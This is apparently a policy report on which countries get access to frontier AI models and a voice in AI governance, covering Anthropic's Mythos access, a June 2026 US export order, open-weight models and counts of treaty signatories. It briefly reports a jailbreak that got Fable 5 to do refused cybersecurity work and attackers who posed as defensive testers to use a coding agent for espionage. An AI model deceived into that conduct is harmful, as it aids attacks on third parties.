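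India is the only one of the 14 in the Global South, and it qualifies by both Group of 77 membership and income. Business Today also cited a Bloomberg report that the technology companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services would get access, along with CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team. The Indian government had been in talks with US officials about using Mythos to check critical systems.

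India is part of Glasswing even though it isn't in the Network, while Kenya is in the Network but not among the 14 countries. India's large software industry, which the rest of the world depends on, probably helped it more than a seat in the Network would have. Anthropic counted more than 15 countries, so the newspapers may have left out a second Global South country.

Anthropic's method of choosing partners works against small countries. It looked for organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That figure wasn't a formal threshold, but the national electricity company of a country with 15 million people could not have reached it.

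There is a reasonable case for choosing partners this way. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, users in Malawi can install the same update as users in Germany. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them, so giving the model to more organisations would not by itself have sped up the fixes.

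But this doesn't help with software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system or identity register. A government that wants the strongest model to check such software has to get access itself or trust a foreign company with its code. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need such tools, and it planned to expand to many more countries. Ten days after the June announcement, the US government stopped the company from supplying its newest models to any foreigner.

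### The June 2026 export order

American export controls on AI began in October 2022 with restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a rule that would also have covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe its three tiers of countries, with preferential access for 18 close allies, near-total restriction for countries under arms embargoes, and caps on imported computing power for all other countries. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025 before its main obligations took effect, but the law behind it remained in force.

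On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used that law against two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had blocked Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, from cybersecurity tasks. The department sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export without setting a general rule. The requirement covered every foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

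The letter arrived at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately, which led to the worldwide shutdown. Customers who used the models through large cloud companies lost access at the same time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its other models were unaffected, so foreign customers could still use Claude, but not its two strongest versions.

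Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers kept access to the earlier Mythos Preview, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which had reportedly just joined Glasswing, lost its access.

Anthropic then held daily talks with the government, and the two models returned in stages:

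| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| 26 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Customers worldwide | Some US organisations, with plans to add others at home and abroad |

The Commerce Department's second letter, of 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and the approved organisations, none of them foreign, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The organisations included many of the largest American companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that there were now "appropriate safeguards" for certain trusted partners, as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos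 cybersecurity AI model*.

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown, with tighter safeguards.

### Why the government acted, and who objected

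Anthropic said the first letter cited national security but gave no details. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to do cybersecurity work it was supposed to refuse. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found weaknesses in the model and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took part in discussions with the government before the order.

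Two other reported reasons had more to do with foreigners. In the story that the South China Morning Post published, Reuters described a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse powerful models. Engadget wrote that US officials were reportedly concerned that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos 5.

The fear of foreign misuse had some basis. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which attackers used its coding agent against about thirty organisations. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that the agent had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's account of the campaign's success.

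A rule based on nationality addresses neither problem well. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can. The spies in the 2025 campaign used ordinary commercial accounts and told the model they were doing defensive testing, so a customer's stated nationality wouldn't have revealed much. The government eventually accepted tighter safeguards instead of the ban, which suggests the jailbreak was the main concern.

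Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" didn't justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but jailbreaks are common enough that the argument is hard to dismiss.

**OpenAI's position** was less clear. The Los Angeles Times noted that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had earlier urged the government to protect the country's lead by promoting American AI around the world. Cutting off foreign customers conflicts with that approach. But OpenAI complied two weeks later when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6, and it gave the authorities details of its chosen partners.

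**The civil-liberties objection** is that restricting the software itself, rather than chips, may violate the US constitution, a concern reported by the same newspaper. The closest precedent is the 1990s disputes over encryption, when the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The comparison is imperfect because a Claude customer receives the model's answers, not its code.

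A more practical concern is privacy, because a company would have to know every user's nationality to comply without another worldwide shutdown. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider controls for identifying users' nationality. Foreigners living legally in the United States could then lose a tool that their American colleagues kept, and citizens would have to prove who they were.

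Allied governments objected that they couldn't plan around such an order. French president Emmanuel Macron warned publicly that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the Commerce Department published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped the US government would never use this power. Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so it stood to gain from that conclusion.

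Anthropic's quarrels with the Trump administration may also have contributed to the order. The two had already clashed over the Pentagon's use of Claude, and a July column in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, suggested that the administration might be coercing a company it disliked. That can't be the whole explanation, because the government put similar pressure on OpenAI that month.

### Mythos outside the United States since July

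Anthropic sells Fable 5 in every country the company supports, but it is less clear who can use Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced on 1 July that access to both models was "now restored". However, The Edge Singapore reported that only some US organisations had Mythos 5 back, and that Anthropic would work with the government to extend it to more Glasswing members, including those abroad. A July column in Business Standard also described Mythos 5 as limited to specific partners, who had to accept much stricter terms.

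These accounts are compatible if "restored" meant only that Anthropic could again supply the model to partners it had approved. The licence requirement ended on 30 June, so the remaining limits on foreign use seem to come from Anthropic's own choices and its understanding with the government. Informal limits like these can be harder for a foreign government to contest, because there is no published decision to challenge.

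The next version, Mythos 5.1, was initially available only to American organisations. Britain has since regained access to the latest models for testing, but that access doesn't necessarily extend to British hospitals or banks. It is unclear how many of the foreign organisations admitted to Glasswing in June now have a current Mythos model, and whether the Indian ones ever received one.

Woodward and Rogoyski expect the US government to use this power again, because governments tend to reuse tools that have worked once. They also cite the government's reported approval rights over other developers' customers as evidence. The White House's September request about UK AISI supports their view, although it concerned testing.

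The United States has commercial reasons not to cut off other countries' access. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and customers who fear a shutdown will look for other suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with GPS. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems, partly because the United States could deny them the GPS signal in a crisis. Few countries could afford to build their own frontier models, so the alternative for most is to use models that other countries give away.

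### Open-weight models as a way round the limits

People in the 21 countries that Anthropic excludes can still download open-weight models. Whether this makes up for losing Mythos depends on how capable those models are, what it takes to run them, and whether developers keep publishing new ones.

Kimi K3 is the best test so far. UK AISI and CAISI evaluated it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The last row of the table gives its overall score on the 41 browser-engine vulnerabilities.

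| Test | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | About 17 | 28.5 for leading US models |
| Full attacks completed, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest closed models |
| Score on the browser tasks | 32 per cent | 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model |

The gap between 17 steps and 28.5 is large, but the US models were tested with their safeguards off. An ordinary foreign customer could find Kimi K3 more useful than a stronger American model that refuses cybersecurity tasks, because Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The eight-point lead over older open models on browser tasks is uncertain because it comes from a single benchmark.

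The missing safeguards are also a danger. A hospital in a poor country can use Kimi K3 to look for flaws in its systems, but a criminal can also use it to find flaws and attack the hospital. Even one full success in ten attempts is a concern for an organisation with weak defences, because an attacker can try again.

A country also needs the hardware to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes if stored at one byte each. That would fill the memory of 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, leaving none to process requests. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips.

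Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion and its power needs at 130 to 180 megawatts. At the same rate, 64 chips would cost $2 million to $3 million and draw about 100 kilowatts, though a small buyer would probably pay more per chip. Almost any government could afford that, but a single installation of this size could serve perhaps a few ministries or a university, not the whole population.

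Most users will therefore rent an open model from a cloud company, which brings back some of the dependence they were trying to avoid. A cloud company can block a customer or a country, and a government can order it to. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep their own copies of the weights and enough computers to run them.

Future open models could also become harder to get. In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked the government to base any safeguards on a model's capabilities and uses, not on whether its weights were public. Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite case in Washington the same week. Both sides had money at stake, since OpenAI and Anthropic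 compete with free models and NVIDIA sells the chips that run them.

American limits wouldn't affect a government that already had the weights and its own hardware. Chinese limits on new releases would do more damage over time, because Chinese developers publish the strongest open models. China's commerce ministry called in large technology companies to discuss whether and how to restrict exports of their best models, according to Business Standard. Chinese legal scholars had also discussed a law that could confine frontier systems to domestic release. China had not announced a ban, but a country that relies on free Chinese models depends on the Chinese government keeping its current policy.

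A stored model also falls behind newer ones. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A state that stops receiving new models keeps the ones it has, but attackers elsewhere may get better ones. Much defensive work, such as sorting security logs, reviewing code and deciding which updates to install first, doesn't need the best model. The gap matters more for finding unknown flaws before an attacker does.

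### What a low-income country could afford

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that almost no state can train its own frontier model. They expect a single large training run to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, not counting data centres and scarce researchers. Even the biggest spenders still depend on other countries. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, yet it uses American chips and had to accept limits on its cooperation with China.

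They recommend a layered strategy instead, with six parts:

- negotiated guarantees of access to foreign models;
- domestic computers for inference, meaning running a trained model to answer requests;
- open-weight models as a fallback;
- computing power shared with neighbouring countries;
- long-term training of skilled people;
- basic cybersecurity.

Woodward and Rogoyski were writing about dependent states in general, and their most detailed example is Britain. A low-income country has far less to spend than Britain. A hypothetical one has 20 million people and an average income of $800 a year, and its government collects 15 per cent of national income. That gives the government $2.4 billion a year, or $120 per person, for schools, clinics, roads and everything else. The table applies Woodward and Rogoyski's rough cost ranges to this country, using an example price from the lower part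 of each range.

| Purchase | Their cost range | Example price | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers to run models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | $50 million | 2.1 per cent |
| One model adapted to national languages | Single-digit millions | $5 million | 0.2 per cent |
| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions a year | $20 million a year | 0.8 per cent every year |
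| Laws on data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest | No figure | Small |

Buying the first three would take about 3 per cent of the government's revenue in the first year, which is possible but hard to justify in a country that can't fully staff its clinics. AI chips also lose their value quickly, so the government would have to replace them within several years. The adapted language model is cheap by comparison and could meet a need that foreign developers neglect, though someone would have to collect the training data first.

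The invented country could spend less at first on both of the larger items. A 64-chip installation costs about 0.1 per cent of the country's revenue, though it would also need reliable electricity and engineers who might earn far more abroad. The estimate for testing looks high for a beginner, since the American safety institute had a budget of only $10 million in 2024/25. A few specialists could test open models in local languages for much less, although they could not make Anthropic or OpenAI share an unreleased one.

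Sharing computers with neighbours would reduce the cost further. If ten countries of this kind split a $50 million centre, each would pay $5 million. But nine of them would depend on the host, which could cut them off in a dispute, much as the United States cut off Anthropic's customers. They would need an agreement on how much computing time each country gets and what happens if the host backs out. Woodward and Rogoyski point to European supercomputing partnerships as evidence that such arrangements can work. Those partners were rich and already had common institutions, so poorer regions might find it harder.

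Guarantees of access cost little money, but a country needs bargaining power to get them. Woodward and Rogoyski want producer states to publish their criteria for restricting a model, consult other governments first and make exceptions for allies. Britain lost access in June despite its well-funded institute and close alliance with the United States. A low-income country negotiating alone would have little to offer, except perhaps cheap electricity for data centres, minerals or a promise to limit its ties with China. It would probably do better in a bloc, but any guarantee would still depend on the next administration choosing to keep it.

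Basic cybersecurity is the most affordable of the six and should come first. The AI-assisted attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed mostly exploited old weaknesses, such as missing updates, default passwords and services left open to the internet. They conclude that a pound spent fixing these almost certainly protects a poor country more today than a pound spent training models. Installing updates promptly also gives a country the fixes for flaws that Glasswing partners find, even if none of its own organisations can use Mythos.

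## How good is the evidence that the Global South is under-represented?

Counts of signatories are good evidence that most African, Asian and Latin American governments were missing from the main AI agreements reached outside the UN up to 2024. But the best-known figures are less reliable than they look, and later agreements have narrowed the gap. There is much less evidence about whether the governments that did take part had any influence.

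Whether the Global South is under-represented also depends on what its share is compared with. Group of 77 countries make up nearly 70 per cent of the UN's members, but only 37 per cent of the countries that signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement and about 45 per cent of those that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The published counts give every state the same weight. By population the gap is smaller, because India and China, which have more than a third of the world's people, both signed the Bletchley Declaration.

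### Seven states in everything, 118 in nothing

The most quoted figures come from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body had 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity, according to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025). They took a sample of seven initiatives from outside the UN and counted how many each UN member had joined:

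- the OECD's AI principles (2019);
- the G20's AI principles (2019);
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024);
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022);
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023);
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024).

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

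Those seven countries are the G7. Only G7 members could join the G7 statement, so no more than seven states could have joined everything in the sample. The figure shows that every G7 country took part in the other six items in the sample, but it doesn't show how many other countries were kept out.

Leaving the G7 statement out of the sample would give a better figure of nine states that had joined everything. The report's chart shows two states with six of the seven, and since every G7 member has all seven, these two must lack only the G7 statement. They must also belong to the G20 and have signed at both Bletchley and Seoul, which leaves Australia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Türkiye. One or both may therefore be in the Global South.

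Some later accounts omitted the word "sample". The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) described the seven countries as parties to "all the current significant global AI governance initiatives". The UN's press release had used the narrower phrase "seven recent prominent AI governance initiatives", as quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*.

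The 118 is much better evidence, because a country needed to join only one of the seven to come off the list. The regional differences are very large:

| UN regional group | Members | Joined none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
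| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| All | 193 | 118 | 61% |

Two choices about the sample make the gap look wider. The advisory body left out regional initiatives but kept the Council of Europe's convention, presumably because countries outside Europe helped to draft it. Nearly every European state belongs to the Council of Europe, so the convention alone could keep most of Eastern Europe out of the "none" column.

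African countries got no such credit for their regional agreements. The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence came too late for the count, but it shows roughly how much the rule matters. Okolo and Raji report that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed it in April 2025. One of the 55 is not a UN member, and only six African states had joined any of the UN's seven initiatives, so at least 42 of the 118 countries must have endorsed the declaration. There is still a case for excluding it, since signing a regional text gives a country no say in what the G7 or the summit hosts decide.

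The advisory body also left out the UN's own texts, including UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. UNESCO has 194 member states, so counting its recommendation would have brought the count of 118 close to zero. A text that covers every country can't help to identify which ones are missing elsewhere, which is a fair reason to omit it. But the advisory body was also arguing for new UN institutions, and leaving out these texts made its case look stronger.

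Joining an initiative can also mean very different things. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to negotiate the Council of Europe convention, a binding treaty, but Okolo and Raji found that no Global Majority country had signed it as of July 2025. In the UN count, helping to write that treaty is treated the same as endorsing a finished declaration.

Most of the 118 are not major AI countries. In draft slides about its report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence placed nine of them among the top 60 "AI nations", without saying whose ranking it used, so the other 51 had joined at least one initiative. The gap is modest if influence should follow capability, but very large if every affected state should have a voice.

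### Adding New Delhi

The UN count stops in September 2024, before the Paris and New Delhi summits. Adding the New Delhi Declaration, which 89 countries endorsed, as an eighth item in the sample would lower the count from 118, and limits on the size of the drop can be calculated from the existing figures.

Seventy-five countries had joined at least one of the original seven initiatives, and 118 had joined none. Even if all 75 endorsed the New Delhi text, the other 14 of its 89 endorsers would have to come from the 118, so at most 104 countries have neither joined one of the seven nor endorsed the New Delhi text.

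The lower limit is rougher. Nearly all of the 118 countries belong to the Group of 77, but only about 40 of the endorsers do. Some of those 40, including India and Brazil, had already joined other initiatives, so probably fewer than 40 countries should be removed from the 118. That leaves between about 80 and 104 countries, or 41 to 54 per cent of UN members, compared with 61 per cent in 2024.

The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists Bhutan and Ethiopia among the endorsers, and IANS adds Bangladesh and Guatemala. None of the four belongs to the OECD, the G20 or the Council of Europe, and none signed at Bletchley or Seoul, so all four are probably newcomers from among the 118.

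However, the New Delhi declaration commits countries to very little. A country that endorsed it comes off the list, as does one that promised in Seoul to work on risk thresholds. Coming off the list doesn't give a country access to models either. Ethiopia endorsed the declaration in February 2026, but two months later Anthropic still didn't offer Claude there.

Some of the older groups have also expanded. Morocco decided to join the Global Partnership on AI after a ministerial meeting in Belgrade in 2024, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. The UN count used the partnership's 2022 declaration, so it would miss any country that joined later.

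### Six countries out of 40

Alongside the UN's figure, a second one often appears: only 6 of 40 surveyed countries had signed "all five key international AI safety declarations and initiatives". The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites this figure from Zeng, Lu, Guo and colleagues' *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which scores countries on how prepared they are for AI's dangers.

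The index is not independent support for the UN count, because both include the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Missing those texts counts against a country in both measures. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the index's first author, also co-led the World Internet Conference report that cites it.

The six countries with the top score are France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Besides the two summit texts, the index tracks support for two documents on military AI, from 2023 and 2024, and attendance at the Network's first meeting, which is not the same as signing a declaration. It records only eight of its 40 countries as attending. Those eight are the only Network members in the index, so the other 32 countries could not get the top score. Australia and Canada attended but missed the top score because the index doesn't record them as supporting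 both military documents.

The result depends heavily on which items count:

| Items a country must have | Countries out of 40 |
|---|---|
| All five | 6 |
| The two summit texts and the two military texts | 8 |
| The two summit texts and the Network meeting | 8 |
| The two summit texts only | 20 |

Half of the surveyed countries, including India, Indonesia, Chile, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, signed both summit texts. Fifteen signed neither. Eight of those are European (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Norway, Poland, Portugal and Sweden) and one is Russia. Only six belong to the Group of 77 (Argentina, Colombia, Malaysia, Peru, South Africa and Thailand). The EU signed both texts, so all of these eight European countries except Norway were at least indirectly represented.

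The choice of 40 countries also makes the index a poor guide to the Global South. South Africa is the only African country included. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed at both Bletchley and Seoul, but the index does not cover them.

The overall scores measure readiness rather than representation. Zeng and colleagues conclude that developed countries are generally better prepared. The top of the table mostly fits this pattern, though China is third and Singapore sixth. Further down, Argentina, India, Brazil and South Africa all score higher than Sweden, Denmark and Belgium. Argentina's score may be partly due to a government AI unit for security, which Zeng and colleagues count as a national AI safety institution, although the Argentine notice they cite for it is about tools against cybercrime.

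### Bodies with wider membership

Several newer bodies draw on many more countries, and critics of the counts can fairly cite them. The UN's plans date from the Global Digital Compact, which heads of state adopted by consensus in September 2024. It committed governments to a scientific panel on AI "with balanced geographic representation" and to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the UN advisory body's slides.

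| Body | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, with a commitment to geographic balance | Assesses the evidence on AI's effects, risks and opportunities |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026 | Governments and other interested groups | Discusses AI governance alongside existing UN meetings |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | Experts from 33 countries and major intergovernmental organisations | Summarises the evidence on AI risks and ways to reduce them |

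The 118 countries had lacked a place in a standing discussion of AI that doesn't depend on a host country's invitation, and the UN Dialogue gives them one. But the compact's commitments don't include any power to make binding rules, inspect developers or obtain models for testing. The UN advisory body had itself proposed a modest forum, where states would exchange good practice and report serious AI incidents voluntarily.

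Expert panels represent countries only loosely. The UN panel has 40 seats for 193 states, so about 150 or more have no national on it. A "balanced" panel could have an equal number of experts from each region, or a number proportional to each region's states or population, and these would be quite different panels. An expert's nationality is also a weak sign of whose concerns they will raise, since many researchers from poorer countries have built their careers in richer ones.

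The International AI Safety Report works differently because participating governments nominate people to its panel. This gives them a direct link to the report, but other countries can't nominate anyone. According to ITU, the 2025 edition drew on experts from 33 countries, so about 160 UN members had no part in it. The report describes risks and possible responses, but no government or company has to act on it.

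Existing groups have also begun inviting non-members. France involved India, Kenya, South Korea and Brazil as partner countries at its 2026 G7 summit, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Neither of the two counts would include this, since both record support for texts or attendance at one particular meeting. The G7 leaders' AI discussions covered supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents, so the partner countries were at least present for subjects that affect them.

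### Reviews and first-hand accounts

Okolo and Raji reach the same broad conclusion as the UN count by reviewing treaties, principles, standards and summits and looking for Global Majority countries in each. They found "a glaring absence of Global Majority leadership" in the efforts that Britain, South Korea and France led. Their chapter is a narrative review and doesn't describe a systematic search, so it is more useful for finding examples of under-representation than for measuring it.

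Some of their examples show countries in the Global South taking part in AI governance. Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico belong to the OECD, and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay follow its AI principles without being members. About 13 African countries had a national AI strategy or a draft policy by July 2025. Rwanda leads a Commonwealth consortium on AI, and 10 of the 11 other leading countries are also in the Global Majority. This activity makes it harder to blame these governments' absence elsewhere on a lack of interest.

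Part of the argument about leadership is also out of date, because India has since hosted the summit it was preparing for when Okolo and Raji wrote.

National Law University Delhi's survey of safety institutes is less useful for counting them, because it includes institutes that were only planned.

Participants in the meetings also describe exclusion. Urvashi Aneja said in New Delhi that Global South organisations, communities and states "remain underrepresented in global safety and governance infrastructures", and that many of these countries are unlikely to have their own safety institute soon. According to Digital Watch's summary, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, argued that the "global north" of AI consists of two countries and a few companies. That would make most rich countries outsiders too, and Britain's loss of early access to new models in September 2026 gives this view some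 support.

Both were speaking at the launch of a network that exists to correct the imbalance, so neither was neutral. Thigo has experience inside the Network, though, which few critics have. Quintin Chou-Lambert, a UN official, was more hopeful at the same event. He described a move from Bletchley's narrow focus to discussions that now involve more than 100 countries.

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems already in use across the Global South in ten years. By the strictest definition, there were 10 to 15. In Latin America alone, researchers had documented 234 algorithms in the public sector. The paper found no fully published independent audits for Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

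They describe serious cases. A national child-welfare system in Latin America scored 3.9 million children, and their own audit found that in practice it detected poverty. They delivered the audit report in March 2020, but it was never made public. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but couldn't get access to it.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard doubt that more seats in the Network would help, because safety institutes concentrate on frontier models and don't monitor systems after release. They blame a lack of funding, since no major funder of AI in these countries requires an independent audit. Their foundation carries out such audits and would gain if funders required them. Their count is also a working draft that depends on what they could find, and they could easily have missed unpublished audits or reports in local languages. Even if the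 true number were three times as high, it would be small compared with the number of systems in use.

### Who shapes the texts?

A government's signature on an agreement shows that it accepted the text, but not whether it influenced the wording. Okolo and Raji make the same distinction, arguing that countries should help originate agreements rather than only "sign onto agreements after they have been drafted". By that standard, the rise in Global South signatures between Seoul and New Delhi might not be progress.

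Researchers could measure influence in several ways:

- **Comparing drafts.** They could collect successive versions of a declaration and match the changes to what each government had asked for.
- **Interviewing negotiators.** People from several delegations could describe the same negotiation separately, which would help to expose exaggerated claims.
- **Checking published priorities.** The African Union's 2024 strategy, for example, lists harm to the environment and the loss of native knowledge among the main risks of AI. A researcher could look for these in later summit texts.
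- **Recording roles.** A simple log of who chaired sessions, wrote first drafts and spoke would reveal more than a list of names at the bottom.

Each method has a weakness. Drafts often stay private, and negotiators have reasons to overstate their own part. If a summit text mentions the environment, the African Union may have had nothing to do with it, because European governments wanted that too. A study that combined two or three of the methods would be much more convincing than a study that used only one.

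The UN count, the index and Okolo and Raji's review do none of this. Okolo and Raji call for "clear metrics for measuring inclusion in global initiatives", which suggests that they knew of no established ones. The best evidence of influence is therefore indirect. The clearest case is India's control of the New Delhi agenda, which shows the power of a host but very little about the 80 or so other governments that endorsed the result.

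The material for a proper study of the New Delhi summit exists. Before the summit, EU officials sent member states' delegations a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It opens with participants from "(number) countries", so the drafters wrote it before they knew how many governments would support it. The AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted a version with almost the same opening but no number. EU governments evidently saw the wording in advance. A researcher could start by asking the governments of Bhutan, Ethiopia and Guatemala when they first saw it and whether anyone invited their comments.

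## Does it matter which countries are left out?

Whether it matters which countries are left out depends on what the group is for. Testing a model in Kiswahili takes people who speak the language, and international rules need support from governments that could otherwise undermine them. Neither task requires every government to see which prompts got a model to help with a weapon. The best evidence on what wider groups add comes from the Network's three joint tests. Kenya and Singapore both did useful work in them, but only Singapore is on record as having run the models.

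### Why include more countries?

Most research on how governments could prevent an AI catastrophe has concentrated on the United States, China and Europe. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argued that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could matter too, in four ways:

- Developers could train advanced models on supercomputers or in cloud data centres there.
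- Workers there could supply the human feedback that developers use in training.
- Programmers there could retrain open models and make them more dangerous.
- Their governments could strengthen or weaken international rules.

The point about supercomputers is much weaker now. India had built 18 under its national programme, but the United States and China now dominate the computing power behind frontier systems. Anyone with enough hardware can now download and modify a model as capable as Kimi K3, so the point about open models still holds.

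Abungu and colleagues base their point about rules on earlier negotiations. In climate talks, poorer countries argued that cutting carbon would slow their growth, and in disputes over patents they argued that public health should come first. The same governments could come to see highly capable AI as essential to their development and resist limits on it. The June 2026 export order gave them a reason to suspect that such limits would fall mainly on them.

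The comparison with climate is imperfect because every country emits greenhouse gases, whereas an agreement between the United States and China would today cover nearly all frontier AI development. That may change if the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving about every eight months. In three years it would fall to less than a twentieth of today's level, and many more countries could build models as capable as today's best. A government that had no part in writing the rules might then see little reason to enforce them.

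The argument from consent is that people who bear a risk should have a say in whether others may impose it, whatever their countries can contribute. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes several such risks that have already reached Africa. AI-altered audio clips spread during Kenya's 2022 election. OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation in Ghana that had used ChatGPT to write comments about the presidential election.

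But a seat in an international body goes to a government, which may itself be part of the risk. Segun and colleagues also report that activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe fear the authorities will use facial recognition against opponents. Ugandan police say the technology has helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. A seat for the Ugandan government would be a poor substitute for the consent of the people it watches. Members of the Network also can't veto a model's release, so the argument from consent is much stronger for seats in bodies where governments make rules than for seats in a technical body.

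Defenders in every country need to know what an open-weight model can do, because an attacker in one country can use it against a hospital in another. They don't have to join the Network to find out. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 before its weights were due out. Membership would help more with results that the institutes don't publish, such as details of an unpatched software flaw. Even then, one country's cybersecurity agency could warn another's directly.

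Finally, testers may miss harms they have never encountered. According to Digital Watch, Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Language Hub, warned at the New Delhi summit that a farming tool with a male voice could increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality. A tester in London or San Francisco would probably not think to check for that risk.

### Why keep groups small?

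Some test results would be dangerous if they leaked. A full report on a capable model might describe jailbreaks that still work, or the parts of a weapon that the model explained well. Suppose each member of a group has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking such a report in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then 18 per cent with 10 members and 45 per cent with 30. The 2 per cent is invented, but the chance of a leak grows with membership whatever the true figure is.

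This is a good reason to restrict dangerous results, but many results aren't dangerous. The Network could sort its results into tiers, as the Frontier Model Forum has proposed for biological results. Many countries could then help with a test of fraud in Kiswahili, while only a few would see results about weapons.

Skilled staff are also scarce. For the Network's third test, each new language meant translating 156 tasks and 132 simulated software tools, then having fluent speakers judge the results. Judging is also hard. In the second test, four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes a reviewer changed their mind on a second reading. But new members bring their own staff, so the shortage is only a reason to leave out governments that have nobody to send.

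Small groups are faster. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results a week after the model's launch. The Network summarised its second joint test in February 2025 and published the full report in June. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the Network was developing methods while the two institutes were assessing a particular model. But a four-month wait would be a serious problem with a model like Mythos Preview, which improved noticeably within a month.

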